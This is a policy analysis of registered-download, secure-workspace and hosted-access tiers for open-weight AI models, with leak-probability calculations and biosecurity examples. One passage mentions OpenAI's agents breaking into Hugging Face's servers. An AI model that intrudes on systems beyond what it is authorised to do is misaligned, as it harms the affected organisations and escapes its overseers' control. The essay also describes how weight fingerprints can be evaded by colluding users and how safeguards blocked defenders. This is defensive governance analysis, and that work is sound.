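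### How the tier could work

Suppose a university laboratory trains a model to design new versions of adeno-associated virus that a patient's existing immunity won't block. Gene therapies use this virus to carry DNA into patients' cells, so the model could help doctors treat more people, but someone might try to apply the same method to a dangerous virus. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, put such a model at the third of their four risk levels, partly because it probably wouldn't work well on other viruses.

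Under a registered tier, the laboratory would let a researcher download the weights if her institution confirmed her role and she accepted standard terms. She would promise to keep her copy secure, not share it, and delete it when her registration ended. She would not have to describe her project. Other developers could accept the same credential. GA4GH's Passport could carry it with little change, because a visa identifies a set of terms by their web address and AI developers could publish their own terms.

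The laboratory would know who had downloaded the model and where they worked. It could warn them if it found a fault and refuse new versions to anyone who broke the terms. Researchers who could lose their jobs over a leak would have some reason not to post the weights online.

Registration could admit people whom a developer wouldn't think to invite. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI, warns that developers who choose outside researchers by priority areas of expertise may miss contributions that nobody foresaw. For example, a statistician with no background in virology might discover that the gene therapy model's predictions are overconfident. She could register even though she would struggle to write a convincing virology proposal beforehand.

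The tier is meant for models of intermediate risk, so developers would need a reliable way to identify them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. The standard is new and the paper's own, so a low score doesn't prove that a developer did no useful testing. But without tests designed for open weights, a developer would largely be guessing whether a model belonged in the middle tier.

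### Support for restricted downloads

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has come close to proposing a registered tier for general AI models. Its report *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) would keep most models open, but would let only credentialed researchers download a frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold and had clear scientific value. The report argues that nobody can recall a released model and that licences are hard to enforce, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits.

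Özcan and colleagues give dbGaP and UK Biobank as examples to follow. Both approve individual projects, so they are better precedents for controlled access than for registered access. UK Biobank also became a less reassuring example in 2026, when participants' records from approved projects appeared for sale.

Carter and Butchello offer a more detailed scheme for biological tools. They set easier conditions for hosted access than for downloads, because a host can monitor how people use the model.

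| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

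At level 2, a developer might check an email address and institutional affiliation. Level 3 requires a "reason", but the suggested checks are mostly about the person. The developer could inspect government identification or hold a video call, look for publications or a relevant employer, and ask for proof of training. It would check project plans only at level 4, perhaps by asking for grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows about the work. GA4GH registration with a stronger identity check would therefore nearly meet the requirements for a level 3 download.

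This supports dropping project review at intermediate risk fairly well, but Carter and Butchello developed the scheme from expert interviews and a workshop and did not measure whether the checks prevent misuse.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) also proposes that institutions vouch for people who use biological AI. Its proposal is modelled on the checks banks make on their customers, and adds software that screens the sequences a model generates and looks for activity that doesn't match the user's declared research. A developer could require an institution to vouch for a user before they download a model, but would need to host the model to screen its output and monitor how it is used.

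### Objections from both sides

Some people think developers should restrict open weights less. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies acknowledged that these models carry real risks, but argued that people defending computer systems need models as capable as those attackers use.

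The letter doesn't directly oppose a registered tier, because registration would not be a prohibition. But its point about defenders applies to any system that makes people wait. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked some of the company's attempts to investigate, so its staff used open-weight models instead. If they had needed to register first, even a two-day wait would have been a serious problem.

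Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can help stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different organisations, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most hospitals.

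Others would consider a registered download too permissive for the most powerful models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep open weights for its lower two tiers but not for the top one, mainly because a host can limit use, investigate abuse, update safeguards and withdraw the model, but loses these powers over a downloaded copy. The argument is against unrestricted release, but it also applies to registered downloads, because the developer has no more technical control over a registered user's copy than over anyone else's.

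### Cancelling a credential does not cancel a copy

If a registry suspended a researcher who had downloaded a model, she could not get the next version, but her existing copy would still work. All of Us avoids this problem by keeping participants' records in its workspace.

A registered user's promise to delete the model would be hard to check, as UK Biobank found after it let institutions download data. A leaked model could also help someone harm strangers, whereas a leaked genome mainly endangers the person it describes.

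Encryption might restore some control. The secure computing company OPAQUE has released a standard called Weight Custody Manifest, which keeps the weights encrypted until the user's hardware proves that it meets the model developer's conditions. The developer can withdraw access later if those conditions change. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE tested the exchange on real servers, but that the public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the graphics processor. If an attacker extracted a key from the hardware, the system could not detect the theft.

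This method would also limit research. The hardware has to prove which program is running before it can decrypt the weights, so a researcher who rewrote that program would probably need the developer's approval again. Her access would be more like a secure workspace on her own premises than an ordinary download.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes letting everyone download the same weights but giving authorised users a key that rearranges the weights to unlock restricted knowledge. The researchers built models with 180 million and 650 million parameters, far smaller than the largest current models. A developer could give the key only to registered users, but the key would be small and easy to share, and users would still have it after their credentials were cancelled.

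### How likely is a leak?

Registration may make each user less likely to leak a model, but every new user adds another copy that could leak. If each of N users independently leaks the weights with probability p, then:

*chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

Suppose each user has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the model in a year, whether deliberately or by accident. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 100 users, 63% with 1,000 and over 99.99% with 10,000. For the chance to stay at 10% with 10,000 users, each user's risk would have to fall to about one in 95,000.

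Nobody has good data on the true probability. UK Biobank allows a very rough comparison. It sent GitHub about 80 notices over exposed data in the second half of 2025, and had more than 20,000 researchers on its platform the next year. If each notice concerned a different researcher, about one in 250 exposed data within six months. Some notices may have concerned the same researcher, and it's easier to upload a small data file by accident than the weights of a large model. Still, one in 1,000 a year doesn't look especially pessimistic.

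The formula assumes that users' risks are unrelated, which may not be true. If ten researchers at each of 100 universities share one copy on their university's computers, there are 1,000 users but only 100 copies to steal. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 10%, compared with 63% if every user had a separate copy. But a flaw in software that all the universities use, or a campaign to persuade researchers to release the model, could expose many copies at once.

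Using the same probability for everyone also hides the effect of a few careless users. Suppose 990 of 1,000 users each have a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the model, while the other ten keep it on badly protected computers and each have a one in 20 chance. The chance of at least one leak is about 46%, but it would fall to about 9% if the registry excluded those ten.

Confirming that someone is a professor would not necessarily show that they would be careful with the weights. Security requirements for institutions might help more, but they could be demanding. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders, which RAND expects organisations to introduce over six to 12 months. A large AI company might manage this for one set of computers, but it's hard to imagine 1,000 university laboratories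 doing it to study one model.

### What watermarks could change

A developer could put a different hidden mark, or fingerprint, in each user's copy. This might deter users from leaking the weights, though it couldn't prevent them from doing so. If fear of discovery halved each user's risk to one in 2,000, the chance of a leak among 1,000 users would fall from 63% to 39%. With 10,000 users it would still be over 99%.

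One kind of fingerprint is a secret question to which the model has learned an unusual answer. If a copy of the model appears online, the developer asks it the questions and works out whose copy it was. Several users might combine their copies to hide the model's origin. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by giving each copy a different selection from a shared pool of fingerprints. When three users combined their copies, the method detected them almost perfectly once the pool held more than 2,048 fingerprints, which put about 500 in each copy.

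Combined copies are harder to trace with some other methods. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that users of image models can average the weights of their copies to make a model whose mark does not reliably match any of those copies. The paper proposes a defence that stops the combined model from working well, but the results may not carry over to language or biological models.

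*EverTracer* (2025) tests whether a language model's fingerprint survives when someone removes some of the model's weights or merges it with another model. The method performed well, but the paper notes that researchers have not systematically studied deliberate attempts to make a model forget the material used as its fingerprint. To check for the fingerprint, the developer also needs the probabilities the model assigns to words, which someone running a stolen copy might not reveal.

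These methods are promising for tracing a registered user who leaks a model deliberately and does little to disguise it. They are much less useful against theft, because the mark would identify the researcher whose copy the thief took. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also finds little research on safety tools designed for open-weight models. A developer should probably treat watermarks as a useful extra rather than a reason to admit thousands more users.

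### Three designs for registered users

A developer could use the same registration to control three different kinds of access.

| | Registered download | Registered secure workspace | Registered hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | User's computer | Computers run for the developer | Provider's computers |
| Inspecting the weights | Yes | Yes, inside the workspace | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, but the new weights stay inside | Only if the provider offers it |
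| Private data | Can stay with the user | User must upload them | User must send them |
| Monitoring | None after the download | Operator can log activity and check exports | Provider can log and screen requests |
| After suspension | Copy keeps working | User loses access | User loses access |

Registered download gives researchers the most freedom. Because they have their own copy of the model, they can work without showing the developer their data or depending on its computers, and they can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Having their own copy also means that the developer cannot enforce a suspension.

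A registered workspace comes closest to the All of Us arrangement. Researchers could examine the weights, trace how the model reaches an answer and fine-tune it, but could take away only approved results. This would support interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal workings and often needs the weights. Özcan and colleagues recommend sandboxes for a similar purpose, but these let researchers interact with a model without direct access to the raw weights.

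The workspace would depend on good export checks, as the UK Biobank incident showed. Limiting how much data users can export would protect very large models fairly well. The weights of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. A user allowed to export one gigabyte a day would need nearly four years to export a model of that size. But a model with 650 million parameters might take up only 1.3 gigabytes, so the same user could export it in two days. Many biological models are small, so their operators would need to inspect exports more closely.

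Computing would be the main cost. Researchers might need expensive chips for weeks, and developers might not want to pay for work that could expose their model's faults. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide free or cheap computing for developers who manage access responsibly. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, is planning a platform for data and biological AI tools, with access rules that depend on the risk of misuse.

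A central platform also has to earn its users' trust. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others noted that foreign researchers might find it hard to join a platform run by the US government. A download registry could cause the same worries, but a workspace operator could also watch the research itself.

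Hosted access suits researchers who need a model's answers but not its weights. The provider could use registration to decide which questions the model should answer for each user. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test with 542 expert-written questions and instructions. In this test, models should refuse 249 of them for everyone, and another 149 for the public but not for verified researchers. A virologist could therefore get help with legitimate work without receiving a model that would also answer the most dangerous questions.

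A provider can also find misuse that it did not predict when it admitted the user. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. Monitoring can therefore catch some misuse, but this case doesn't show how much it misses. Under hosted access, a provider's safeguards may also block legitimate security work when it is most urgent, as Hugging Face found.

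### What is a delay worth?

Even a perfectly secure tier would not keep a capability scarce for long if another company released a similar model openly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines results from many tests.

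Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no newer estimate for general capability, but an October 2026 estimate puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months on its own cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this result doesn't predict how soon open models will match a more recent jump in closed models' abilities.

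The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026. CAISI found its general capabilities similar to those of a closed model released about six months earlier, in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of one released about four months earlier, in February 2026. An analysis called *how far behind are open models* argues that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public tests show, although its data are imperfect and the companies hosting some open models may have made them perform worse. A reasonable working range for the gap is therefore four to eight months.

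The table shows the chance that at least one registered user leaks a model before open models catch up, assuming each user has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year and the risk is spread evenly over time.

| Registered users | Four-month lag | Eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 99.9% |

This makes registered downloads look better as a temporary measure than a permanent one. With 1,000 users, the model would have about a 72% chance of staying within the group for four months. A leak after that would probably matter less, because an attacker could already download something similar. But if the leaked model were at the frontier, the leak would shorten the lag.

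The value of those months depends on what defenders can do with them. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, another open model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. If browser makers had several months' warning of this ability, they could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Four months would help much less if a country needed to develop and manufacture a new vaccine.

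The general lag is also a poor guide to specialised biological models. A model trained on a laboratory's own unpublished experiments might have no open competitor for years. Restricting it could protect people for much longer, but registered users would also have to keep their downloaded copies secure for all that time.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers start with closed or structured access, and release weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm. A registered workspace could come between these two stages, letting more researchers look for faults while the developer can still withdraw the model. A registered download could also let more researchers look for faults, but if one of them found a dangerous flaw, the developer could only warn the other users and ask them to delete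 their copies.

### Choosing between the designs

Open release is better when tests find little potential for serious misuse, or when people can already download a comparable model. In either case, registration would take up researchers' time and exclude some independent ones, and if a comparable model were available, an attacker could use that instead. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that US companies regularly release capable models after independent risk evaluations, in return for legal protection when they cooperate on security. That could work better than registration for models that pass, provided the evaluators test what people can do after modifying the weights.

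Registered download is reasonable when the developer could tolerate a leak and researchers have a good reason to run the model themselves. For example, a hospital might want to fine-tune a model on patient records that it cannot send elsewhere. The developer should keep the number of copies fairly small and require basic security from each institution. If open models are likely to catch up soon, the developer should also set a date to reconsider the restriction.

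If a leak could cause lasting harm but researchers need to study the weights, a secure workspace is the better choice. It needs reliable funding for computing, and someone other than the user has to check anything taken out of it. Without those checks, users could take the weights out, as with a registered download, but at greater expense. If researchers only need the model's output, hosted access is simpler and gives them fewer opportunities to take the weights.

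Project review is worthwhile when a genuine researcher could do something dangerous with the model without breaking the general terms. Carter and Butchello give the example of a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on how different variants behave. Confirming a researcher's role would not distinguish a vaccine project from one that could make a virus more harmful. A committee could at least compare the plans. The developer should still keep such a model in a workspace or offer only hosted access, because a downloaded copy could not be recalled if the researcher later changed the project.
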